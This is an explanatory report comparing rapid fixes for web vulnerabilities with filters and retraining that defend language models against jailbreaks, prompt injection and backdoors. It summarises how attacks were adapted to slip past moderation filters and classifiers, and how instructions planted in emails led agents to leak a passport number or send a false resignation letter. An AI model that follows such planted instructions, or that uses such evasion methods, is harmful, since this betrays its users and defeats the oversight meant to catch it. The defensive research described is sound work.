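Vendors had to keep revising their rules. Google Cloud (2021) updated its rules over several days and let customers adjust them if they matched too much harmless traffic. Cloudflare had seen three attempts to exploit the flaw on 1 December, eight days before the disclosure, when no vendor had a rule for it. Graham-Cumming and Martinho advised customers to repair even systems that were not connected to the internet, because a program may log text that comes from other sources.

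Broad rules did have one advantage over the repair when Log4j needed a second update for a related flaw within a week of the disclosure. The existing rules already gave the same protection against that flaw, as Cloudflare explained in *Protection against CVE-2021-45046, the additional Log4j RCE vulnerability* (2021). An optional fourth rule covered more attacks but produced more false positives.

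Similarly, one of React's December fixes, for a related flaw that could freeze a server, was incomplete, and Cloudflare used the same rule for the original flaw and for what the fix had missed. In May 2026, Cloudflare's rules for earlier React flaws already covered newly disclosed ones of the same general kind, according to its *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026). A rule that covers a class of attacks can therefore stop attacks that nobody has reported yet.

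Akhavani and colleagues sent 373,670 automatically varied requests through five major web firewalls on their default settings. The requests contained simple attacks that all five normally block. The researchers left the attack unchanged and altered the rest of the request so that the firewall and the website's software would interpret it differently. They found 1,207 distinct bypasses, counting each pairing of a firewall with a web framework separately. Their table lists Amazon's firewall as the only one they didn't bypass, although their abstract counts it among those they did.

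The 1,207 bypasses fall into just 24 classes. A tool built for the study, which enforces the official format for web requests, corrected or blocked all of them. It fixed the mismatch between firewall and website, so there was no need for a separate rule for each variant.

Results vary widely for attacks that don't rely on this mismatch. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), the free firewall ModSecurity missed 109 of 901 database attacks (12%) from an automated scanner on its default setting. *Beat the Bypass*, a study of more than 360 flaws by the security company Miggo, found that 52% of exploits got past leading firewalls in their default configuration, and that vendors release rules an average of 41 days after exploit code appears. Miggo sells a product to fill these gaps, so it benefits from high figures. Still, a long lag is plausible for ordinary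 flaws, since few get as much attention as React2Shell did.

These tests mostly measure general-purpose rules, which should do worse against a particular flaw than a rule written for it. In an undated survey on virtual patches from the security company LevelBlue, half of the respondents said that a quarter of their patches could still be evaded after a retest.

### Does the underlying flaw get repaired?

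There is little data on how long a flaw stays open behind a virtual patch, and the most relevant figures are old. WhiteHat Security's *Website Security Statistics Report* (2013) combined a survey of 76 organisations with the company's records of flaws in their websites. The 55% with a web application firewall took 8% longer to fix flaws than the others, and their fix rate was 7% lower.

WhiteHat suggests two explanations for this. A firewall may make its owners complacent, or organisations that were already slow to fix flaws may have been more likely to buy one. The survey also counted any firewall, whether or not the owner used it for virtual patches, and only about a third of organisations had one that actively blocked attacks.

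Even if firewalls did cause the 8% delay, it would matter little. WhiteHat's customers took an average of 193 days to fix a serious flaw, so the delay would be about 15 days. A virtual patch that stopped just 8% of attacks over the whole period would more than make up for it. The lower rate of fixing flaws is more worrying, because an owner who never repairs a flaw relies on the virtual patch indefinitely. Owners had fixed only 61% of serious flaws across all the websites WhiteHat tested.

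The React case also suggests that many owners either repair a flaw quickly or leave it for months. One early count of vulnerable systems fell from 77,000 to 29,000 within days, according to CyberInsider's *React2Shell exploitation explodes as botnets now join the fray*. Yet four months after the fix came out, one campaign broke into 766 servers in 24 hours, according to an article on longform.social. Neither figure separates sites with a firewall from those without, so we can't tell from them whether virtual patches delayed the repairs.

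OWASP recommends checking from time to time whether a virtual patch is still needed, but notes that many owners keep it even after repairing the flaw, because the firewall identifies and records attacks better than the website does.

### What carries over to filters for language models

Much of the procedure for virtual patches would work for a language model. A developer can run a new classifier in logging mode on live traffic to see what it would have blocked. Judging the results is harder than with a web firewall, where letters in a customer-number field are almost never legitimate. A question about a virus could come from a biologist or from someone planning an attack, and a person may have to read the conversation to tell which.

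Developers could also copy Vercel's bounty and pay for bypasses as soon as a new filter is running. Like Vercel's second defence, log reviews could catch successful jailbreaks that the live filter missed, as long as the reviews don't miss the same ones.

A separate classifier may interpret a disguised request differently from the model it protects, a mismatch like the one Akhavani and colleagues exploited in web firewalls. Vercel responded to React2Shell partly by making its firewall parse the format that React uses, so that both would interpret requests the same way. A probe should have less of this problem than a separate classifier because it works from the model's own activations.

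Filters on AI models also carry the risk of an outage, so a model developer has to decide in advance what happens if a filter crashes. If the service fails open, meaning it keeps running without the filter, the main model's training still stops many harmful requests but won't reliably stop the jailbreak the filter was added to block. If the service blocks everything, all users lose access. A developer could vary this by subject, for example by blocking only requests about biological weapons until the filter is working again.

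Firewall rules and model filters are less alike in purpose. Cloudflare's rule was most useful to site owners who hadn't yet installed an available fix. Users of a hosted model don't have to install fixes, so its filter instead protects the model until the developer finishes retraining it. Retraining takes far longer than the two days React's developers needed for their fix.

Web defenders can also list the valid inputs for a field, or reject any request that departs from the official format. Model developers lack this option because language models accept ordinary language, which has no such format. Their filters have to recognise harmful requests among many harmless ones, which makes them closer to what OWASP calls denylists. Attackers find these easier to evade than lists of valid inputs.

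The biggest difference is how long a filter has to stay. Once a site's owner has installed a complete fix for React2Shell, the site no longer needs the firewall rule against it. Retraining rarely rules out a jailbreak completely, so a model developer has no such obvious point at which to remove a filter, and filters can accumulate. If a model had 20 filters and each wrongly blocked a different 0.1% of legitimate requests, together they would block 2%. Combining them in one classifier could reduce that loss, but each time the developer added a new jailbreak, they would have to retest the classifier against all the old ones.

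## How well does a filter built from a few examples stop a new jailbreak?

A filter trained on a single example of a jailbreak can stop nearly all repeats of it and most simple variants, and a developer can have one ready in about a day. It is much less effective against attackers who keep changing the jailbreak until it gets through. The developer also can't start building it until somebody notices the jailbreak.

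### Building a filter from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers learn to block each new class of attack soon after it appears, rather than keep looking for a defence that no attack can beat. They pointed out that people had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release.

To use their method, the developer first collects one or more prompts that got past the safeguards. A language model then writes imitations that use the same technique to ask for other prohibited things. Peng and colleagues, who included researchers at Anthropic, had the model make 1,000 attempts for each attack class. The developer updates the filter using these imitations and some ordinary harmless requests, then tests it on new attacks of the same kind and on variants that were not in the training data. The developer also checks how many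 harmless requests the service now refuses.

The tests covered six attack classes, including disguised requests, prompts written by a second AI model and conversations that become harmful over several turns. The variants changed each attack a little, for example by using a different disguise. The researchers defended OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier to screen the prompts sent to each model, and compared five ways of updating the defence.

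| Method | What the developer changes | How it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the classifier | The classifier's weights | Best on both seen attacks and variants |
| Text patterns | A list of patterns that block any matching prompt | Strong on seen attacks, much weaker on variants |
| Similarity scoring | A simple statistical model that compares prompts with known attacks | Also much weaker on variants |
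| Examples for the classifier | The five most similar known attacks, shown to the classifier with each prompt | Weaker overall, but held up better on variants |
| Added instruction | Text attached to the user's prompt to neutralise the attack | Gained little from more imitations |

Training the classifier on one example of each attack class cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on those classes and more than 15 on variants of them. If an attack originally worked on 30% of attempts, an attacker would now need about 800 attempts for each success when repeating it unchanged, or about 50 when using a variant.

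Most of this improvement came from the imitations. Without them, attacks on the service with the trained classifier succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over seen attacks and variants. With 1,000 attempted imitations per class, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the imitations also helped, but less.

All five methods made the service refuse more harmless requests. Training the classifier added the fewest refusals, but the test probably made it look better than it is. The researchers had adjusted the classifier to keep refusals at their old level, and they took its harmless training examples from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations they also used to measure refusals.

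### Filters go out of date

A filter gets worse over time if nobody updates it, because attackers move on to new prompts. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

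Weekly updates prevented nearly all of this decline. With false positives held at 0.1% of harmless prompts, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the updated one missed 0.3%. If a service gets a million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks, either detector would wrongly block about 1,000 harmless prompts a day, but the fixed one would miss about 42 jailbreaks and the updated one about three.

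After the first month, the updates needed no human labels. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless requests, and the researchers retrained it on those labels. This worked as well as using correct human labels for every prompt. The method depended on attacks changing slowly enough that last week's detector could still recognise most of this week's jailbreaks. With less labelled data at the start, or longer gaps between updates, more mistakes got into the training data. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed when false positives were held at 0.3%.

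| Human-labelled data at the start | Time between updates | Updated with its own labels | Updated with human labels | Never updated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | One week | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| One week | One week | 2.7% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| One week | One month | 4.4% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| One week | Two months | 4.5% | 0.4% | 4.5% |

In the last row, the updates achieved nothing unless people labelled the data.

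Attacks on a real service may change faster than those Piet and colleagues studied. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from just 76 templates on one website. The researchers sampled them according to users' votes, so the changes over time mostly reflect which templates were popular. People wrote nearly all of the jailbreaks by hand, and each fit in a single message. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it.

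### Updating a filter on a live service

A developer needs more than the classifier. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, compare filters for language models to antivirus software. Neither is certain to stop a new attack, so the supplier has to keep finding attacks and sending out updates. Their system has one part that turns reports of new attacks into protections, another that collects and monitors data, and a third that releases updates without interrupting customers' work.

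In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese technology company Sangfor describes how it has updated its commercial filter since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. AI models then take five hours to write about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. Checking the samples takes three hours and training the filter takes six, which makes 16 hours in all. Some updates need a further stage of training, which brings the total to 24 hours. When staff did this work by hand, each threat took 40 to 90 hours.

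Between April and June 2026, Sangfor needed to add 15 new threats to the filter, and the system successfully added 14. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the AI models that write the samples are weak in such languages. Three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail were topics the filter hadn't covered, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks.

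Updates can reduce false positives as well as missed attacks. In tests on role-play prompts, Sangfor's original filter caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After the update it caught 98% and blocked less than 2%. The training data contained harmless requests written as role-play, so the filter could no longer identify attacks by role-play alone.

Sangfor also guards against new fixes undoing old ones. Every update trains a fresh copy of the filter on samples kept from all earlier threats, which is practical because the filter is tiny compared with the models it protects. The system scores the new filter out of 100, counting both missed attacks and false positives, and releases it only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Small losses could still add up, since each filter is compared with the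 previous version, but after six updates the filter scored at least 96 on all six threats.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tries to block attacks before anyone has reported them, by training classifiers from written rules. Staff write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model then writes prompts and answers of each kind, and software rewrites them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained its original input and output classifiers on this material, and the output classifier could stop an answer partway. If a new danger emerges, staff can change the rules and generate new training data.

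Anthropic invited about 183 outsiders to attack a prototype. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours looking for a single jailbreak that would get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody succeeded, even though an answer counted if it had only half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it impractical to deploy.

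The next version was practical, raising refusals by just 0.38 percentage points while cutting the attack success rate in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's web page announcing the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model during a week-long public test. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

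This result is better for the defence than it may look. Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and closed the gaps those users found. The participants also had an automatic grader that checked whether each answer was detailed enough, which someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions.

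In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare the original design with three successors, the last of which is the combination of probe and classifier that Anthropic developed for live use. They asked outsiders to attack each design. In the table, a serious break is a jailbreak that got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions with half the detail of an unguarded model.

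| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Attempts | Serious breaks | Share of live traffic blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

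The final design uses little compute because the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores stops more attacks than using either alone. This design blocks 0.05% of traffic, which includes truly harmful requests, so the false positive rate must be lower than that. But these refusals don't affect all users equally. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions.

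It is less certain that the final design is harder to break. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious break but no universal jailbreak. If it had been as easy to break as the original, they would have found three or four serious breaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

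The results also depend on who is attacking. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the design that combines a small classifier with a larger one, but experts outside the programme found some. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### When attackers adapt to the filter

Researchers often test jailbreaks on a model with no filter, which makes the jailbreaks look more dangerous than they are on a real service. Xin and colleagues tested ten published attacks on seven models, with six different filters checking the prompts and in most cases the answers. At least one filter detected nearly every attack, but that alone isn't very informative because one of the six, Meta's PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt in a separate test. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model used as a filter, let through no more than 9% of the prompts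 from any attack.

But a good filter can be slow and expensive, and it can flag many harmless prompts. In the test with ordinary prompts, o3 caught 99% of the harmful ones but also flagged 14% of the harmless ones. It took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per exchange. Llama Guard caught 96%, flagged 6%, and took 0.03 seconds. The harmless prompts were on the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones, so both filters would probably flag a smaller share of everyday traffic.

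Most of these attacks were not designed to get past a filter. Xin and colleagues therefore modified one of them, an automated attack that rewrites its prompt until the model gives a harmful answer. The new version kept rewriting until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. This raised its success rate from 28.4% to 88.3%, close to the 97.6% it achieved with no filter.

Xin and colleagues conclude that filters make jailbreaking take meaningfully more effort, even for attackers who adapt. In this test, however, the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. The test used a single attack, a small model and a general-purpose filter. A classifier trained for one dangerous subject would probably be harder to get around, and the many hours people spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers support this.

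A filter's high score on variants that researchers chose before building it is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who can choose a variant afterwards. If a filter stops 990 of 1,000 variants, the attack success rate is 1%. But an attacker who finds one of the other ten can use it repeatedly and share it.

Peng and colleagues' variants have this weakness, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers who learn how the defence works may be able to exploit it. Sangfor tested its filter on customers' traffic and copies of published attacks, not on people trying to beat the latest version. The figure of over 99% for the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 likewise applies only to the technique in the report. The time skilled people need to break the updated filter is a more useful measure for attackers who adapt. With Anthropic's original design, the four jailbreaks that got the model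 to answer every question took an average of 27 hours to find.

### No one can patch an attack they haven't seen

Building a filter quickly matters less if the attack goes unnoticed for long. Suppose an attacker needs 30 hours to find each jailbreak and starts looking for another only when the current one stops working. If the developer notices each jailbreak immediately and blocks it 24 hours later, the attacker has a working jailbreak 44% of the time. If the developer takes ten days to notice and still needs 24 hours to build the filter, that rises to 90%. Building the filter in one hour instead would then make almost no difference.

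Sangfor's 16 hours begin only when its staff confirm a threat. They learn of new jailbreaks from customers, their own tests, research papers and online forums, because jailbreaks vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable. The system does search live traffic for new harmful topics. It groups similar conversations that differ greatly from the filter's training data, but it alerts staff only when a group reaches 30 conversations, so a rare attack might never trigger an alert.

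Looking for unusual prompts also fails when a harmful prompt looks ordinary. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, a filter that updates itself when it detects unusual prompts. AdaptiveGuard never updated for two kinds of misinformation because the prompts read like normal text.

Piet and colleagues built a monitor that instead checks what a prompt can do. When a model gives an answer that looks harmful, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it came with. It then combines the jailbreak with ten other prohibited requests and tries them on a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak. The researchers tested the monitor on two classes of automated attack that were not in the training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% from one class and 79% from the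 other, while the regularly updated detector caught 10% and 14%.

The monitor's false positive rate was about 1%, so a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms, far too many for people to review one by one. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to flag possible new attacks for analysts, not to update a filter automatically. Sangfor also has people check the examples, because attackers could otherwise send misleading prompts to corrupt the filter's training data.

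A monitor that catches only half of an attack's uses may be good enough if many people use the attack. If each use had an independent 49% chance of escaping, the chance that the first five all escaped would be only about 3%. But some attacks may escape every time. The monitor looks further only if the answer seems harmful, so a jailbreak that makes the model disguise its answer could avoid it completely. Attackers had already used disguised answers to get past Anthropic's original classifiers.

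Developers can also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues expect these payments and monitoring to work best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use techniques similar to those criminals use. They also warn against relying on rapid response alone where one harmful answer could do great damage. Rapid response is better suited to harm that takes many exchanges, or to jailbreaks that people try on minor requests first, because the developer has time to react. The developer gets no warning if someone finds a jailbreak privately and saves it for one serious crime.

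## What does retraining the model add, and what can it break?

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) points out that filters leave the model's own safety training unchanged. Retraining aims to make the model refuse even when no filter recognises the attack, but the developer can only find out what else has changed by testing the model.

By 2015, researchers were already training image classifiers on examples designed to fool them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) cites a 2019 finding by Tsipras and colleagues that in some settings a model can resist such attacks only by getting worse at its ordinary tasks. More recent experiments suggest that large language models can avoid most of this loss.

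### How developers retrain a model

To retrain a model, the developer first needs many attacks that work. A few reported prompts are not enough, so another model usually writes more. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave an attacking model a limited number of tries against GPT-5-Mini, the model they were retraining. The attacker saw the result of each try and revised its prompt. Because GPT-5-Mini kept improving, the successful attacks became harder as training went on.

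Next, the developer needs an example of what the model should have done in each case. Shi and colleagues added a warning to the prompts that had fooled Gemini and let it answer again. They kept only the answers in which it ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. In effect, they used a filter to produce the behaviour they wanted, then trained that behaviour into the weights.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) give the model a harmful request without the jailbreak, record its refusal, and train it to respond the same way when the jailbreak is present. This works only if the model refuses the plain request, but the answers are always up to date. Answers saved from an earlier project may follow rules the developer has since changed, or may come from a weaker model and make the new one worse. Irpan and colleagues tested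 this on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and found that training on an older model's answers gave worse results than training on fresh ones for every model they tried, apart from one tie on one measure.

The developer can then train the model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the example answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Poorly designed scoring can teach the model a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues used simple tasks that a short program could score, such as keeping a PIN secret. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, counting refusals as failures, and ordinary tasks to protect the model's other abilities.

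Before releasing the retrained model, developers have to refit any probe and repeat their tests of ability, safety and refusals, including tests against jailbreaks they fixed earlier.

The training run itself can be short. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) repaired a model with 32 billion weights in about 23 minutes on a machine with four high-end chips. On the attackers' side, Shi and colleagues could create a highly successful attack against an unprotected Gemini 2.0 for less than $10. Testing and release probably take most of the time needed for a fix, but there are few public figures for either. One outside firm spent 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, which was released twelve weeks after Fable 5, but these figures don't show how long it takes to fix one jailbreak.

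### How much harder the model becomes to attack

The best comparison of retraining with filters concerns prompt injection. Shi and colleagues planted instructions in an email or calendar event to make Gemini send the user's passport number to an attacker. They ran three automated attacks, each tuned to its target model, on Gemini 2.0 and then on the retrained Gemini 2.5. The retraining had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the attack success rates without a filter.

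| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain language, by branching search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Plain language, learning from feedback | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points for both tools, so the training did carry over to a tool it hadn't covered. But an attacker will use whichever attack works best, and the best attack on the calendar tool still succeeded 94.6% of the time. That attack also took half as many queries to develop as it had against Gemini 2.0.

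Retraining looked much more effective when Shi and colleagues tested it on old attacks. They used 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, with five tools that were not in the training data, and the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. As with filters, stopping old attacks is weak evidence that a retrained model will stop an attacker who adapts.

These figures may understate the training's effect, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0. Models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, since they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

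Shi and colleagues then tried the warning, an instruction to the model not to reveal private information, as a filter. The next table shows how well the best calendar attack worked against each combination.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 100% |
| Retraining only | 94.6% |
| Warning only | 10.8% |
| Both | 6.2% |

The warning accounted for nearly all of the drop in attack success. If the two defences had acted independently, the attack would have succeeded about 10.2% of the time against both (0.946 × 0.108). The actual rate was slightly lower, so each defence may make the other a little more effective. This is plausible because the training examples were answers the model had given under a similar warning. But the gap is small and could be due to chance, since finding a good attack involves some luck.

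The warning also has a drawback that the table doesn't show, because some users want the model to pass on private information, for instance to give their passport number to a travel agent. Most of the other filters did badly. The other three that changed the prompt barely helped Gemini 2.0. Another filter, which looked for odd text, let the best attack through more than 90% of the time, even when set to flag 1% of harmless material by mistake. So a filter can beat retraining by a wide margin, but only if it suits the attack.

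Guo and colleagues tested retraining more cleanly by comparing the same model before and after, though they did not compare it with a filter. They trained GPT-5-Mini to rank its instructions by source: the system prompt first, then the application's developer, the user, and finally any text from a tool such as a search engine. When instructions conflict, the model should obey the higher-ranked source. Across 16 tests, it did so in 94.1% of cases after retraining, up from 84.1% before. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which cut failures by about two-thirds.

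The training set contained no jailbreaks, because a simple program can't judge whether an answer is dangerous. Yet after training, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy. This is good evidence that retraining can help against attacks nobody has collected, the main benefit a developer would want from it beyond what a filter provides. But when the system prompt conflicted with the application developer's instructions, the model chose correctly 86% of the time both before and after training. About one in eight of the human attacks also still succeeded.

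### Loss of ability and excess refusals

Guo and colleagues also checked what the training had done to the model's ordinary work. Higher is better on every line.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting harmless requests, similar to the training tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Accepting harmless requests, from another collection | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| PhD-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
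| Competition mathematics | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Share of chat comparisons won against an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Score for a style that users prefer | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Excess refusals didn't become a problem. The harmless requests in the training data probably explain the first line, but the second line shows hardly any change on unfamiliar tasks. The model did get worse at conversation, which standard science and mathematics exams would not have shown. Guo and colleagues consider this loss slight, but it affects everyone who chats with the model, while the final version of Anthropic's classifiers blocked only about one exchange in 2,000. A developer therefore has to weigh slightly worse answers for everyone against blocked answers, which are a much bigger nuisance, for a few.

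Shi and colleagues report that training Gemini 2.5 on attack data caused no noticeable loss of ability. Their public evidence is the model's score of 1392 on a leaderboard where people compare models' answers, which put it level with other leading models. Because that score measures only the finished model, it doesn't show how well the model would have done without the attack data.

The two results may differ because Google included its attack data in the general training of a new model, whereas Guo and colleagues retrained a finished one. If so, the retraining method that does the least damage is also the slowest, since users have to wait for the next model.

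Retraining can also undo earlier safety work, even when the training data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and reports that methods designed to prevent forgetting reduce the damage. Gao and colleagues found that several existing repair methods left a model more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks than before. Sangfor's precaution is to train a fresh copy for every update, which would cost far more with a large model than with a small filter.

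Safety training may be fragile partly because it depends on a small part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* proposes removing the neurons most responsible for refusals, a few at a time, while training continues, so that other parts of the network have to learn to refuse as well.

Developers can't assume that a method that works on a small model will also work on a large one. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy tests, a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers was extremely effective on the smallest model, which has two billion weights, but it did worst of all the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

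### OpenAI's repair of the Atlas browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes retraining this agent after the company found a new class of prompt injection in its own testing.

An automated attacker, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, found the new class of attacks. It could try each attack in a simulator before settling on a final version. The simulator returned a full record of what the agent would do, including the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

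OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, focusing on the attacks that had succeeded against the current one, and released it to all Atlas users. The same update strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI says that records of successful attacks often reveal ways to improve monitoring or the agent's standing instructions, as well as the model's weights.

The case shows that a developer can retrain a deployed model in response to a single attack class, and that OpenAI thought this was worth doing alongside other safeguards. But OpenAI didn't publish the attack success rate before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked. It also didn't say how long the retraining took, what it cost, or whether the new agent was worse at ordinary tasks or refused more of them. Because the model and the safeguards changed together, even a large drop in successful attacks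 wouldn't show whether the retraining was necessary.

OpenAI was also under less pressure than it would be after a public jailbreak, because it had found the attack itself and the announcement doesn't mention anyone else using it. A browser agent may be easier to retest than a general chat model, since it does a narrower range of work.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) takes this as a reason to question whether AI agents can ever work safely across the open web.

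### Repairing a planted backdoor from one failure

If engineers could find the exact cause of a jailbreak, they could repair the weights as they would a faulty line of code. Gao and colleagues come close to doing this for backdoors, which are weaknesses that somebody plants by tampering with the training data. A model with a backdoor refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a certain phrase.

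Their method, Patcher, needs one reported failure, access to the weights, and 300 clean example prompts, half harmful and half harmless. It starts by looking for the trigger. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the reported prompt, it calculates how sensitive the harmful answer is to that token:

Sᵢ = ‖∇ₑᵢ L‖

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i inside the model, and L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. A high Sᵢ means a small change to the token would greatly change that probability. Patcher splits the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. In most tests, this group included more than 90% of the trigger's tokens, along with a few that weren't part of the trigger.

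Patcher then inserts the suspected trigger into the harmful examples and trains the model to refuse them both with and without it. The training minimises the sum of three penalties. The first is for failing to refuse, and the other two are for drifting from the original model's word probabilities, one on harmless prompts and one on harmful prompts without the trigger.

In one test on an eight-billion-weight Llama model, Patcher reduced the backdoor's success rate from 96% to 0%. Accuracy on the model's main task, judging whether a text was positive or negative, fell from 95% to 93%. The backdoor still worked 93% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 96% of the time after an earlier one-example repair from *Safety at One Shot* (2026), though that method was meant for models that had lost their safety training during fine-tuning. Across four tasks and five kinds of backdoor, Patcher kept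 the attack success rate on the Llama model at or below 5%. On some tasks accuracy fell further, by up to five percentage points.

Gao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the two penalties for drifting, the model still refused nearly all the attacks, but its accuracy fell to 49%, no better than chance. Without the trigger in the training examples, accuracy held up, but the backdoor still worked at least 88% of the time. A targeted repair therefore requires both knowing what to change and keeping everything else the same.

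Jailbreaks are much harder to target with retraining than backdoors. Every use of a backdoor relies on the same planted trigger, so breaking the link between that trigger and the harmful answers stops them all. To plant another trigger, the attacker would have to tamper with the training data again, whereas a jailbreaker only has to find new wording. Patcher also worked on backdoors triggered by a type of scenario instead of a fixed phrase, cutting the attack success rate from 72% to 1%, but the training data had still created one particular link for it to break.

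The correct behaviour is also easier to define for a backdoor, because the model already refuses the same request without the trigger. Many jailbreaks exploit the uncertain boundary between what a model should answer and what it should refuse. Patcher always trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit subjects where harm depends on context. The repaired models resisted ordinary jailbreaks about as well as they had before the repair, as the method was designed to ensure. This result doesn't show that one reported jailbreak would be enough to retrain a model against a whole class of attacks.

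### How long does a fix have to take?

Google and its critics disagree about how quickly a developer can fix a jailbreak. Google's AI bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, doesn't cover jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company thinks a bounty is the wrong format for problems with a model's content, and asks people to report them through its products instead. It says fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough.

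In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain that reports made inside a product record details such as the model version, which safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". This retraining involves diagnosing the behaviour, deciding what the model should have done, training it and testing everything again. Nothing in the experiments above suggests that a developer could do all this for a large general model in a few days.

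Barton-Cooper and Gleave seem to mean methods like the rapid-response filters of Peng and colleagues. Another quick filter, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), typically reached its best performance against a new kind of attack after two rounds of updates. Neither approach changes the main model.

Both sides can be right about speed, but Google's own research supports the critics on one point. In the Gemini study, which Flynn co-wrote, a warning in the prompt stopped about nine in ten attempts without any retraining. Google may have good reasons not to use that warning in its products, but the need for long-term training doesn't explain why acting on a report should wait for that training. A temporary filter could provide protection until it is done.

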